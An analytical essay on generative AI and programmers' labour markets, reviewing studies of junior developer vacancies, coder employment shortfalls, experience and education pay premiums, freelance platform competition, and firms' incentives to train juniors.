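Job advertisements show what employers are looking for, which payroll records do not. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, studied US advertisements that the data company Lightcast collected from thousands of websites. They counted a developer vacancy as junior if it required three years' experience or less and as senior if it required four or more. Over the year after ChatGPT's release, junior vacancies fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones, compared with the year before. Both kinds declined, and this figure measures only the additional decline in junior vacancies.

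Mechanical engineers provide a check on whether junior technical hiring was falling everywhere, because their work overlaps less with what language models can do. Their ratio of junior to senior vacancies showed no clear break. In other computer and mathematical occupations, junior vacancies also fell relative to senior ones, but software developers had a further drop of 11–13%. Among developer vacancies, the fall was larger at the biggest firms, at about 20% compared with 13% elsewhere.

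The average experience required in developer job advertisements rose by about four months in a year, from 5.30 years to 5.64. Employers could have raised the requirements for the same job titles, or advertised a larger share of senior jobs, such as principal engineer, that already required more experience. Westby and colleagues calculated that higher requirements within the same titles accounted for almost all of the increase, and the changing mix of titles for only 0.01 years.

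Beginners can therefore lose out even when the number of advertisements for "software engineers" stays the same. Job titles are also a poor guide to the experience premium. If software engineers now have an extra year of experience on average, average pay under that title can rise without employers paying more for the same person.

AI skills don't seem to have protected beginners. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior vacancies asking for skills in AI or machine learning fell from 1,915 to 1,029 a month, or 46%, while senior ones fell from 4,338 to 3,934, or 9%. Westby and colleagues give larger percentages because they divide by the later numbers. They also report that juniors' share of the vacancies asking for problem solving and communication was higher than earlier trends predicted. The result for communication is weak because they extended a one-year decline until it predicted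 a share of zero, so almost any actual share would have been higher than predicted.

### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a better way to measure its effect than comparing occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger did this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, a 2025 study of résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. As in the payroll records, slower hiring was the main reason for the relative decline in junior employment. The decline was largest in wholesale and retail trade, so it was not limited to technology companies.

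Raymond and Dillon similarly found that firms adopting Copilot cut junior hiring by roughly 40%, a result that concerns programmers directly. But firms choose whether and when to adopt AI. A company that advertised for AI specialists in 2023 may also have been reorganising, cutting costs or moving into more complex products, any of which could favour senior staff. Junior hiring also fell very soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have built much with it. Some may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. In that case AI was still the cause, but the fall is weak evidence of how much junior work it could replace at the time.

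### What the missing 500,000 coders means

Crane and Soto ask whether firms employ fewer coders of all ages than they otherwise would have. Their "coders" include developers, computer programmers, web developers and some scientific occupations, about 3.7% of US workers. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards. This continued growth is hard to reconcile with claims that programming jobs are collapsing.

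Some of that slowdown could have come from slow growth in the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto therefore built a counterfactual, an estimate of how coder employment would have changed if it had simply followed those industries. Suppose 60% of coders work for software consultancies and 40% for banks. If the consultancies' other staff grow by 3% in a year and the banks' by 1%, the prediction for coders is

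0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.2%.

If the number of coders grows by only 1% instead of the expected 2.2%, something specific to coders accounts for the difference. The method assumes that weak sales or high interest rates reduce employment in all of a firm's occupations by the same percentage, while a new coding tool changes the mix of occupations.

Coders were already growing about 1% a year more slowly than this prediction before ChatGPT. Afterwards the shortfall was about 4%. The 3% a year that Crane and Soto report is the difference between the two. Applied to about 5.7 million coders for three years, it gives

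5.7 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000.

This estimate is the gap between actual employment and a hypothetical path, and most of the missing jobs were never created, so nobody lost them. Crane and Soto also expect that many of the missing coders found work in other occupations, perhaps as managers who still write some code. Their estimate leaves out any jobs AI created elsewhere by making the economy more productive.

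The estimate is also uncertain. When Crane and Soto made their group of coding occupations larger or smaller, nearly all the results still pointed to slower growth, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Their counterfactual relies on a household survey, and a larger survey of employers shows a sharper slump in the industries where coders are concentrated. In the employer survey, those industries went from growing 3.8% a year before the pandemic to shrinking 1% a year after ChatGPT's release, a slowdown of nearly five percentage points. Crane and Soto's regressions imply that their counterfactual allows for a slowdown of less than three points. If the employer survey is more accurate, more of the slowdown in coding jobs came from the industries' wider slump and less from anything specific to coding.

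Crane and Soto saw no break in coders' average wages around 2022, though a growing share of experienced workers could hide one.

### A recovery led by senior jobs

Developer vacancies have picked up since these slumps. Tech Times UK reports that US developer listings on the job site Indeed rose by almost 15% from late February 2025, while listings for all jobs fell by 7%. Developer listings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. That implies they were roughly 37% below it when the rise began, so the rise has reversed only about a quarter of the decline.

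Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in job listings between May 2025 and May 2026. This could reflect little or no shift towards senior roles, depending on their share of listings in May 2025. If that share was already 71%, it did not change. If it was 50%, growth of 15% in total listings would have raised it only to about 53%. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the growth, and some of these were also senior.

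The rise began around the time Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. This gives some support to the idea that cheaper code can increase demand for people who direct and check it, but a rebound from a deep slump would look much the same. The rise may also have stopped. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, wrote in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based on job openings at over 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Those data don't cover banks, hospitals and other employers of programmers, which could still be expanding.

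### Rival explanations

ChatGPT's effects are hard to isolate because, when it was released, interest rates had been rising since March 2022, technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring, and a recent tax change had made software development more expensive.

High interest rates make employers cautious, which hurts beginners most because firms have to train them before they become productive. Yet the payroll gap barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that the most rate-sensitive jobs, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. However, the sensitivity measure comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss a start-up that had to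 stop hiring engineers because investors no longer had cheap money.

**The end of the pandemic boom.** Technology firms hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, then cut back. The payroll gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. A technology slump alone therefore doesn't explain the general pattern. These results can't show why young programmers lost ground, though, because leaving out computer occupations removes them from the data.

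The boom could explain much of the vacancy study's results. When layoffs put many experienced engineers on the market, an employer can ask for more experience at the same salary. Earlier research that Westby and colleagues cite found that employers do raise their requirements in weak labour markets. Mechanical engineers are a poor comparison if they did not go through a similar boom and bust. Other computing occupations are a better comparison, and the extra fall for software developers relative to them is the strongest evidence that something else contributed.

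**Tax rules.** From 2022, American firms had to deduct domestic software development costs over five years instead of all at once. Before then, a firm that spent its entire $1 million in revenue on developers' salaries had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in tax on the remaining $900,000, at the 21% corporate rate. That could easily prevent a small company without spare cash from making another hire.

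Crane and Soto cite one study that found the tax rule reduced research and development spending and another that found no cut in firms' internal spending. Their own estimate still shows slower growth in coder employment in industries that employ relatively few coders, where the rule probably mattered less. The rule also applied to both junior and senior salaries, so it explains a general slowdown better than a gap between juniors and seniors. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025, but young workers in exposed occupations continued to lose ground into 2026.

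**Remote work and offshoring.** If an employee never comes to the office, a firm may prefer someone who needs little training or hire a cheaper programmer abroad. Neither remote work nor offshoring explains well why the gap for young workers in the payroll records also appears in jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller. But programming is among the easiest jobs to do remotely, so both could still affect programmers. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and lower junior hiring in data from online profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the payroll records. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to remote work.

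None of these studies counts the programmers that American firms hire overseas. A job that moves to Bangalore disappears from US payrolls just as it would if an AI agent had replaced the programmer. For programmers, offshoring is therefore harder to rule out as an explanation than interest rates or the tax rule.

**Timing.** The various starting dates give the best clue to how much each cause mattered:

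| Evidence | When the decline appears |
|---|---|
| Coder employment relative to industries, statistical test for breaks | June 2022, before ChatGPT |
| Junior developer vacancies relative to senior | Almost immediately after November 2022 |
| Coder employment relative to industries, gap widens clearly | Mid-2024 |
| Young workers in exposed jobs, allowing for each firm's overall hiring | 2024 |

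The last row comes from comparisons within firms, which remove anything that affects a whole company equally. In these comparisons, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they conclude that other factors at least partly caused the earlier fall. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) puts the within-firm decline at 16%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that such estimates still show a decline but have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up.

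ChatGPT is unlikely to have changed what thousands of employers wanted within weeks. The models of 2022 often produced faulty code, and coding agents did not become common until 2025. The end of the boom probably caused most of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI has probably contributed more since 2024, when the tools were better and interest rates had stopped rising. AI's share of the total decline is unknown. The 14–15% fall in junior vacancies comes entirely from the early period, so it is weaker evidence about AI than the continued widening of the payroll gap.

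### What follows for the experience premium if pay is slow to adjust

Employers may hire fewer beginners long before they cut beginners' pay. Jonathon Hazell and Bledi Taska found that employers seldom lower the wage they advertise for a job, even when workers are plentiful. A firm that starts graduates on $80,000 may hire eight instead of ten and keep the salary the same, to avoid upsetting recent hires or attracting weaker applicants. The experience premium would then look stable while demand for juniors fell.

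The relative-wage equation gives a rough idea of how much pressure on pay this could hide. Suppose seniors earn $160,000 and juniors $80,000, a premium of 100%. At those salaries, employers now want 19% fewer juniors for the same number of seniors, a figure borrowed from the payroll study for illustration. The ratio of seniors to juniors rises by

1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23.

If pay adjusted instead until employers wanted the old number of juniors again, the ratio of senior to junior wages would have to rise by a factor of 1.23^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio would rise about 11%, taking the premium from 100% to 122%. With an elasticity of 5, the premium would reach only 109%, because employers would use juniors in place of seniors after a small cut in junior pay. If AI caused only half of the fall in demand, its effect on the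 premium would be about half as large.

Pay may never adjust by that much. If discouraged students choose other careers, fewer beginners will compete for the remaining jobs, which would support junior pay and keep the premium closer to 100%. A recovery in demand for software would also support junior pay.

Even with no change in salaries, experience becomes more valuable if beginners can no longer count on getting a programming job. Suppose 100 people who would once have found junior jobs at $80,000 enter the market, and 19 of them now end up in other work at $45,000. Their average pay is

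0.81 × $80,000 + 0.19 × $45,000 ≈ $73,400.

The senior programmer on $160,000 earns 118% more than this group, although the experience premium among employed programmers is still 100%.

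## What pay records show

US survey data suggest that since ChatGPT's release, the pay premium for experience has grown slightly in occupations exposed to AI, while the premium for education has shrunk slightly. But programmers are only a small part of those occupations, and the experience premium may be shrinking on freelance platforms.

### Schooling and experience in exposed jobs

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested their model of codified and practice-based knowledge on pay data from January 2018 to June 2026 in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, on the index that Davis used, with the least exposed quarter. Software developers are the largest occupation in the most exposed group, which also includes accountants, secretaries and teachers. The comparison group includes truck drivers, janitors and waiters.

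The researchers estimated how much more workers in the same occupation earn for each additional year of schooling or experience, and how that difference changed after ChatGPT's release. The survey doesn't record how long people have done their job, so the researchers calculated experience as age minus years of schooling minus six. A 35-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer therefore has the same measured experience as one who has been coding since college.

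The results are in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. For small changes, one log point is almost exactly 1%. Economists use them because they add up: ten years of experience worth 2 log points each make a gap of 20 log points, or

e^0.20 − 1 ≈ 22%.

Before ChatGPT, a year of schooling added 7.5 log points to pay in exposed occupations. That return then fell by 0.55 log points relative to the comparison group. The pay gap between two colleagues who differ by four years of college would shrink from about 35% to 32%.

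The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for someone three years into a career. It hardly changed at fifteen years and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five. The estimated change turns negative at 18.1 years.

The experience premium depends on the sum of these yearly changes. Levy Yeyati and colleagues don't report that sum, but it follows from their estimates, which lie on a straight line. The line starts at about 0.31 log points for a new entrant and reaches zero at 18.1 years, so the pay gap between an entrant and someone with 18 years' experience widened by

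½ × 18.1 × 0.31 ≈ 2.8 log points.

The later losses offset only part of this gain. The pay gap between an entrant and someone with 25 years' experience is still about 2.4 log points wider than before, and the gain disappears entirely only at about 36 years' experience.

These are small changes. If people with 18 years' experience used to earn 100% more than entrants, they would now earn about 106% more. Before ChatGPT, workers in the exposed occupations with 25 years' experience earned about 31% more than those with five years' experience. By the same calculation, they would now earn about 32% more.

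The gap seems to have widened because beginners' pay fell further behind the comparison group's than experienced workers' pay did. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earned 3.2 log points less than if her pay had kept up with that group's. Their equation implies a shortfall of about 5.9 log points for a new graduate and 3.1 for one with 18 years' experience. Pay in the comparison group, which includes waiters and truck drivers, may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, so the difference between these shortfalls is more reliable than any of them alone.

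### How well the estimates hold up

The survey measures senior programmers' pay poorly because the Census Bureau hides the exact earnings of the best paid to protect their privacy. Until March 2023, it recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884.61 a week, or $150,000 a year, as earning exactly that much. It then began recording the best paid as earning the average for the top 3% of earners that month. These limits affect 11.5% of workers in exposed occupations and 0.7% in the comparison group. The median software developer earns only about $14,000 a year less than the $150,000 cap, so many senior developers must earn more than the cap. If an employer raised a senior engineer's salary from $160,000 to $250,000, the old records would have shown no change.

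Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat such a worker as earning at least the cap and estimate the rest by assuming the logarithm of pay follows a bell curve. They also repeat the analysis in several other ways. The last column below shows the result of the same straight-line calculation for each version. Italics mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Version | Return to a year of schooling | Return to a year of experience, at 3 years | At 25 years | Pay gap between 0 and 18 years' experience |
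|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 | +0.26 | −0.12 | +2.8 |
| Same pay cap in every year | −0.53 | +0.25 | −0.12 | +2.7 |
| Capped pay after April 2023 taken at face value | *−0.09* | +0.40 | −0.10 | +4.7 |
| Without computer and mathematical occupations | −0.49 | +0.28 | −0.11 | +3.1 |
| Workers with a college credential only | *−0.91* | +0.43 | *−0.12* | +5.0 |
| A different index of AI exposure | −0.42 | *+0.06* | −0.09 | +0.3 |

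Using the recorded pay without adjustment almost eliminates the fall in the return to schooling. But this version gives every top earner in a month the same pay, whether they have a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, which hides part of that return. Applying the old cap to every year is a fairer test, and it changes the result little.

The result for experience is less certain. The main estimate at three years has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.46, so the true widening could be a small fraction of 2.8 log points or nearly twice that. The result also depends on which occupations count as exposed. The gap between entrants and experienced workers hardly changes under the alternative index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which is based on whether a language model could greatly shorten each of an occupation's tasks. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues allowed the change to follow a curve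 instead of a straight line, the early gain was about as large but no longer statistically significant, and the turning point moved to anywhere between 13 and 19 years.

The finding that the return to schooling fell has problems too. The researchers also compared the two least exposed quarters of occupations, where AI should have had little effect, and found a fall of 0.49 log points. The gap between those two groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT, though the main comparison showed no such earlier trend. When the exposure index is split, exposure to image generation goes with a fall of 0.70 log points, and exposure to language modelling with a statistically insignificant fall of 0.14. If chatbots had made codified knowledge easy to obtain, one would expect the larger fall to go with language modelling.

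The timing only partly matches what one would expect from improving AI. The return to schooling was down by 0.91 log points in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when few employers had reorganised work around it. It was down by only 0.12 in the third year and by 1.01 from November 2025 to June 2026. The extra return to early-career experience was steadier, at 0.26 to 0.36 log points throughout.

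Changes in who has a job could also affect the results. If employers now hire fewer but stronger young people, the true gap has widened by more than 2.8 log points. If hiring has instead become more selective mainly for people with three to five years' experience, the first years of experience look more valuable than they are. The survey data can't distinguish between these two possibilities. The share of workers under 30 fell by 1.4 percentage points in exposed occupations relative to the comparison group, but that shift began before ChatGPT's release.

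The estimates also say little about programmers in particular. Computer and mathematical workers are about 15% of the exposed group. Suppose early-career experience had gained no value at all for them. As a rough average, adding them to the other exposed occupations would lower the estimate at three years from 0.28 to

0.85 × 0.28 ≈ 0.24,

and the survey is far too imprecise to detect such a difference. The version limited to people with a college credential may be closer to programmers' situation, since most programmers have degrees. It implies a widening of about five log points, but that group also includes managers, lawyers and teachers.

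### Other evidence on the education premium

A 2026 working paper by E. Absawy at Reichman University in Israel also combines the same US survey with AI exposure scores, and finds that the education premium rose. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point to the pay cap as an important difference. For a graduate who earned $3,200 a week throughout 2023, the survey recorded $2,885 under the old rule and the average for top earners, which might be $4,500, under the new one. Her pay hadn't changed, but the recorded figures would show a large raise. Workers who earn more than the cap are mostly well-educated people in exposed jobs, so the rule change can make the education premium appear to rise just when AI might be affecting it.

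That plausibly explains much of the disagreement. Levy Yeyati and colleagues' estimate moved most of the way to zero when they took the recorded figures at face value. But it did not become a clear rise, so other differences probably matter too. Their analysis also lets the value of experience change separately from the value of schooling.

Evidence from China points to a falling education premium. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. The researchers had five language models score each occupation's exposure to generative AI, then averaged the scores by neighbourhood. After 2022, advertised pay in more exposed neighbourhoods fell relative to less exposed ones, by about 14% for each standard deviation of exposure in 2018. The link between exposure and higher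 pay was weaker in neighbourhoods with more educated workers. The researchers suggest that AI made skilled tasks such as coding easier while educated workers kept crowding into the same districts.

The size of the fall makes it hard to attribute to AI alone. The estimate for 2023 is 17.5%, although ChatGPT was not officially available in China. It shrinks to about 10% in 2024, when the tools were better, and is no longer statistically significant. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had already peaked in 2021, around the time the Chinese government tightened its rules on technology companies. The researchers controlled for the tighter rules, the pandemic and the property slump, but all three affected the same few districts. Their data are also neighbourhood averages of advertised pay, so a change in the mix of jobs advertised could lower them without any change in what a degree is worth.

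### Average pay in exposed occupations

Davis reported in February 2026 that average wages in computer systems design had risen by 16.7%. That rise was unusual even among industries exposed to AI. In the most exposed tenth of industries, wages rose by 8.5%, one percentage point more than nationally, and employment fell by 1%, compared with 5% in computer systems design. Part of the 16.7% rise may reflect a change in the mix of workers rather than higher pay for the same workers.

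Davis also tested whether the effect of AI exposure varied with how much an occupation rewards experience. The table shows how wage growth after 2022 changed with one standard deviation more exposure.

| Occupation's experience premium | Change in wage growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 percentage points |
| Higher than in 90% of occupations | +0.2 percentage points |

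Only the first of these is clearly different from zero at the median or below. Davis treats each occupation's experience premium as fixed and tests whether average pay grew faster where the premium was already high. Davis concludes that returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations, but the regression doesn't measure changes in the premium. Suppose an exposed occupation pays juniors $80,000 and seniors $144,000, a premium of 80%. If everyone gets a 10% raise, average pay grows quickly and the occupation fits Davis's pattern, but the premium is still 80%. The pattern would also appear if junior and senior pay stayed the same and employers hired fewer juniors.

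One could test this directly by calculating the experience premium in each occupation over several consecutive years and checking whether it grew more where AI exposure was higher. The official wage estimates that Davis used could support such a test if they are comparable from year to year. Davis's result is consistent with a growing experience premium but does not establish that it grew.

According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI chatbot use to official Danish earnings records. It found no effect on average pay and ruled out one larger than 1% in either direction. This seems to conflict with the US estimates, in which graduates with fifteen years' experience lost 3.2 log points.

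The two designs measure different things, though. The Danish study measures how adopting a chatbot affects a worker's earnings. If chatbots lower pay across a whole occupation because many more people can do the work, users and non-users both lose, and comparing them may show no difference. An average of zero can also hide opposite changes. If seniors gained 2% and an equal number of juniors with the same total pay lost 2%, the average effect would be zero, but the ratio of senior to junior pay would rise by about 4%. The study appeared in 2025, so it can't include much of what coding agents have done since.

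### What developers earn by seniority

Payroll records are still the most direct evidence on developers themselves. In those records, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22–25 than for older ones. But in the household survey, pay grew slightly faster for people with about 18 years' experience than for entrants.

Several differences could explain this. Most of the workers behind the survey estimate are not programmers, and the survey doesn't measure developers' pay above $150,000. The payroll figures have no such cap, but they leave out stock and bonuses, and a change in the mix of young developers employed may have raised their average pay. The survey estimates hold schooling and occupation fixed, which removes some of that effect but not the part due to differences in ability.

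The two sources disagree, but both show only small changes in the experience premium among employed developers by mid-2026. A change of a few percent in either direction would be hard to detect with these data.

### Extra pay for AI skills

Experienced programmers might protect their pay by learning to use AI. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* reports that freelancers who do AI-related work on its online marketplace earn over 40% more per hour than those who do other work. This is a simple average that compares people who build AI systems with everyone else on the platform, including data-entry workers. Most of the people in the second group would probably earn less even if AI skills had no effect on pay.

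The pay premium for AI skills is smaller when the jobs compared are more similar. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) summarises earlier research in which job advertisements that asked for AI skills offered 5–10% more than others with a similar job title or from the same firm. A study of UK economics students by Nick Drydakis, summarised by IZA, a labour economics institute, found that those with AI skills got interviews for jobs with about 10.5% higher pay. That figure is based on the pay attached to the jobs, which the students were not necessarily offered.

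Pouliakas and colleagues also used a survey of workers in 29 European countries to compare programmers who wrote AI code with programmers who didn't. The AI programmers earned significantly more, and differences in measured characteristics left a large part of the gap unexplained. The unexplained part could be a reward for AI skills or for ability that the survey didn't measure. The best programmers may have moved into machine learning first, and they would have earned more in any field. Part of the AI programmers' pay also depended on performance, which made their earnings less certain.

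The European survey dates from spring 2021, before ChatGPT, and it defined an "AI programmer" as someone who wrote programs with methods such as machine learning. Asking a coding agent to fix a bug is a different skill that far more people can learn. Even people with the older skill are hard to count. In the survey, 7.9% of workers with at least upper secondary education qualified as AI developers, while another study that Pouliakas and colleagues cite put the AI workforce in rich countries at 0.34% of employment. They dropped 401 less educated survey respondents who said they programmed with AI, because many worked in shops or manual jobs and had probably misunderstood the question.

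*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, an analysis of Upwork data by OpenAI, found that AI-related projects had much larger budgets than others. On hourly contracts, clients offered somewhat more per hour for AI work, but the difference in hours was much greater. A freelancer who moves into AI work may therefore earn more mostly by working longer on each contract. If nearly every programmer uses agents, employers have little reason to pay extra for that skill. It would then be a requirement for getting the job, and could affect the pay advantage of experienced programmers only if seniors and juniors learned it at different rates.

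### Freelance platforms

New competition could show up on freelance platforms before it does in salaried jobs, because anyone can open an account, clients choose a new worker for each project, and hourly rates are public. An employee's salary may stay the same for a year after her work has lost value, but a freelancer can lose the next project to someone else.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They wanted to know whether clients had started to care less about skill and more about price. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer gets from four kinds of information:

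- how she describes herself, including her title and listed skills
- her credentials, meaning her education, past jobs and portfolio
- her reputation on the platform, from past contracts and clients' ratings
- her hourly rate

To measure how much each kind of information contributed, they fitted the model with all sixteen combinations of the four kinds. They then averaged how much adding each kind changed a freelancer's predicted number of contracts. Finally, they compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed job categories and in categories with no exposure.

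| | Whole period after ChatGPT | Last year of data |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three kinds of skill information | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as a sign that AI is turning skilled work into a commodity, which buyers choose mainly by price. The 7.8% is easy to misread, however, because a translator's title and work history show both how good she is and that she is a translator. When demand for translation falls, the model attributes much of the fall to her title and work history, even if clients choose among translators exactly as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the contributions must add up to roughly the fall in contracts, and they put more weight on the finding that price moved the other way.

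Their comparison of stronger and weaker freelancers is more informative. They split freelancers into two halves by the number of contracts each would have been predicted to get before ChatGPT, based on their skill information. The top half's advantage in the most exposed categories shrank by 6.2% relative to unexposed categories, and by 10.3% in the last year of data. If the top half had been getting three times as many contracts as the bottom half, a 10.3% drop would leave it with about 2.7 times as many. Demand also shifted from more expensive freelancers to cheaper ones by 7.9% in the last year, but the shift over the whole period was too small to distinguish from zero.

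These results are less certain than the number of contracts suggests, because exposure varies only between the 102 job categories. When Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores at random among the categories, about a third of the shuffles produced a change in the skill gap at least as large as 6.2%, and 17% produced one at least as large as the last year's. Only 0.5% produced both the last year's smaller skill gap and its shift to cheaper workers. The researchers also had freelancers' profiles and rates only as of March 2026, so the data leave out people who had already closed their accounts, perhaps because they could no longer find work.

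For programmers, the larger problem is how the study measures exposure. It uses a narrow version of Eloundou and colleagues' index that counts only tasks a language model could halve in time without any further software. Translation scores 0.80, writing 0.62, and web development 0.31. Software development scores 0.053, below law and architecture. Taken literally, the main estimate would imply a fall in the contribution of skill of only

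7.8% × 0.053 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.5%

for software developers. That ranking is hard to believe now that coding agents can finish tasks that take a person days. In effect, the study puts most programmers in the nearly unexposed comparison group. If AI also weakened the advantage of skilled programmers, the estimates for translators and writers would be too small, and nobody could learn the effect on programmers from them.

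The index also explains some of the apparent conflict with the household survey. There, software developers are in the most exposed quarter of occupations, so the two studies are largely about different workers. The studies also measure experience differently. Siddiq and Zhang combine degrees, past jobs and clients' ratings, so a freelancer with twenty years' experience and few ratings could be in the bottom half. They also count contracts rather than measure pay.

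Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans studied how 312,143 freelancers applied for jobs each month on a leading platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Many new freelancers joined, while total earnings and the number of contracts stayed steady, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. If, for example, the number of people sharing the same total grew by a fifth, average earnings per person would fall by about 17%. The newcomers may have earned little and taken little from established freelancers, but the competition was strong enough that established freelancers changed how they applied for work.

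AI can also make it harder for a skilled freelancer to stand out. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written proposals for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Tailoring a proposal to the client's project used to take effort, so clients could learn something about the applicant from it. According to Siddiq and Zhang's summary, AI made tailoring easy and reduced the advantage it brought. This resembles what Ye found for code portfolios, but here it affects people who compete for each new project. A programmer with a long list of satisfied clients can still point to it, unless clients decide that a cheaper programmer they don't know, using an AI agent, is good enough.

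Most salaried senior programmers are better protected than freelancers. Replacing an employee who knows a company's systems costs far more than choosing a different freelancer for the next website, and her employer can't easily compare her with outsiders by hourly rate. If non-specialists and cheaper programmers do erode the value of experience, freelancers who build small, self-contained products are likely to lose income first. Payroll records don't include most freelancers, so they could show stable salaries at large companies even while freelancers lose income.

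## How today's hiring changes the future supply of experienced programmers

Many of the people who could be senior programmers in the mid-2030s are looking for their first job now. If employers turn many of them away, experienced programmers could become scarce, and their pay advantage could grow later even if it hardly changes today.

In a hypothetical industry with 100 senior programmers, five leave each year and five juniors who have finished five years of training replace them. Employers then cut their intake of juniors by a fifth, about the size of the employment shortfall among young workers in US jobs exposed to AI. The number of seniors stays at 100 for five years because the juniors already in training started before the cut. After that, only four juniors finish training each year, so the number of seniors falls by one a year, reaching 90 fifteen years after the cut.

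A smaller stock of seniors raises their premium only if employers still want as many of them. The table uses the relative-wage equation with an elasticity of substitution of 2 and a fixed number of juniors. The assumed premium is 100% when the stock stays at 100 and demand does not change.

| Seniors that employers want at the old pay | Experience premium with 90 seniors |
|---|---|
| 100 | 111% |
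| 90 | 100% |
| 80 | 89% |

Even in the first case, the premium would rise modestly over fifteen years, and with an elasticity of 5 it would reach only 104%. Higher pay might also bring back some of the many computing graduates who move into management by middle age.

### Hiring freezes and later shortages

How many juniors a firm hires also depends on how many seniors it already has. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms with a fixed number of tasks to divide between seniors and juniors. If AI makes seniors much more productive, the existing seniors can do nearly all the tasks, so firms almost stop hiring juniors. When those seniors leave, firms have too few people ready to replace them.

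The next table uses the model's equations and the values from one of its illustrative examples, in which AI raises a senior's output from 1.4 times a junior's to about 2.4 times.

| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

Friebel and colleagues call the people who should have started in period 1 a "lost cohort". Those who arrive one period later find plenty of jobs. In the long run, the number of juniors per senior returns to its old level, because it depends only on how fast people learn and leave:

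juniors per senior = d_s ÷ [q(1 − d_j)].

Here d_s and d_j are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each period, and q is the chance that a junior qualifies as a senior.

Programming will probably not swing this much. In the illustration, 41% of seniors and half of juniors leave each period. If 5% of seniors left and a fifth of juniors moved up each year, the model would produce these swings only if one senior did the work of nearly five juniors.

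In the basic version of the model, a shortage of seniors doesn't raise their pay premium, because an employer can always use several juniors instead. If seniors and juniors complement each other, a shortage does raise the premium. People who enter the field during a hiring freeze struggle to find a job, but those who find one earn more later because few others trained alongside them.

### Who pays for training

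Even if a shortage of experienced programmers is coming, firms may not train more juniors now. The economist Gary Becker explained that a firm that pays to teach skills that are useful anywhere can lose the worker to a rival that paid nothing. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano describes the usual solution, in which juniors do enough useful work to cover the cost of their training. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review.

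Suppose a junior programmer earns $80,000 a year, takes up $30,000 worth of a senior's time and produces work worth $110,000, so the firm breaks even. If an agent can do $40,000 of that work for almost nothing, the firm loses $40,000 a year on her. It can't recover the money later, because once she can produce $150,000 a year, rivals will offer her about that much. She might gain by accepting $40,000 a year while she trains, but she may not be able to live on that, and a bank may not lend her the difference because it can't repossess her skills if she defaults.

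Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* models when training juniors remains profitable. AI raises the floor, which is how much a junior must know to be more useful than the AI, and may raise the ceiling, which is how much a fully trained person can produce with AI. If the ceiling is more than e (about 2.72) times the floor, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, seniors have less knowledge left to trade for juniors' labour, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could make it unprofitable.

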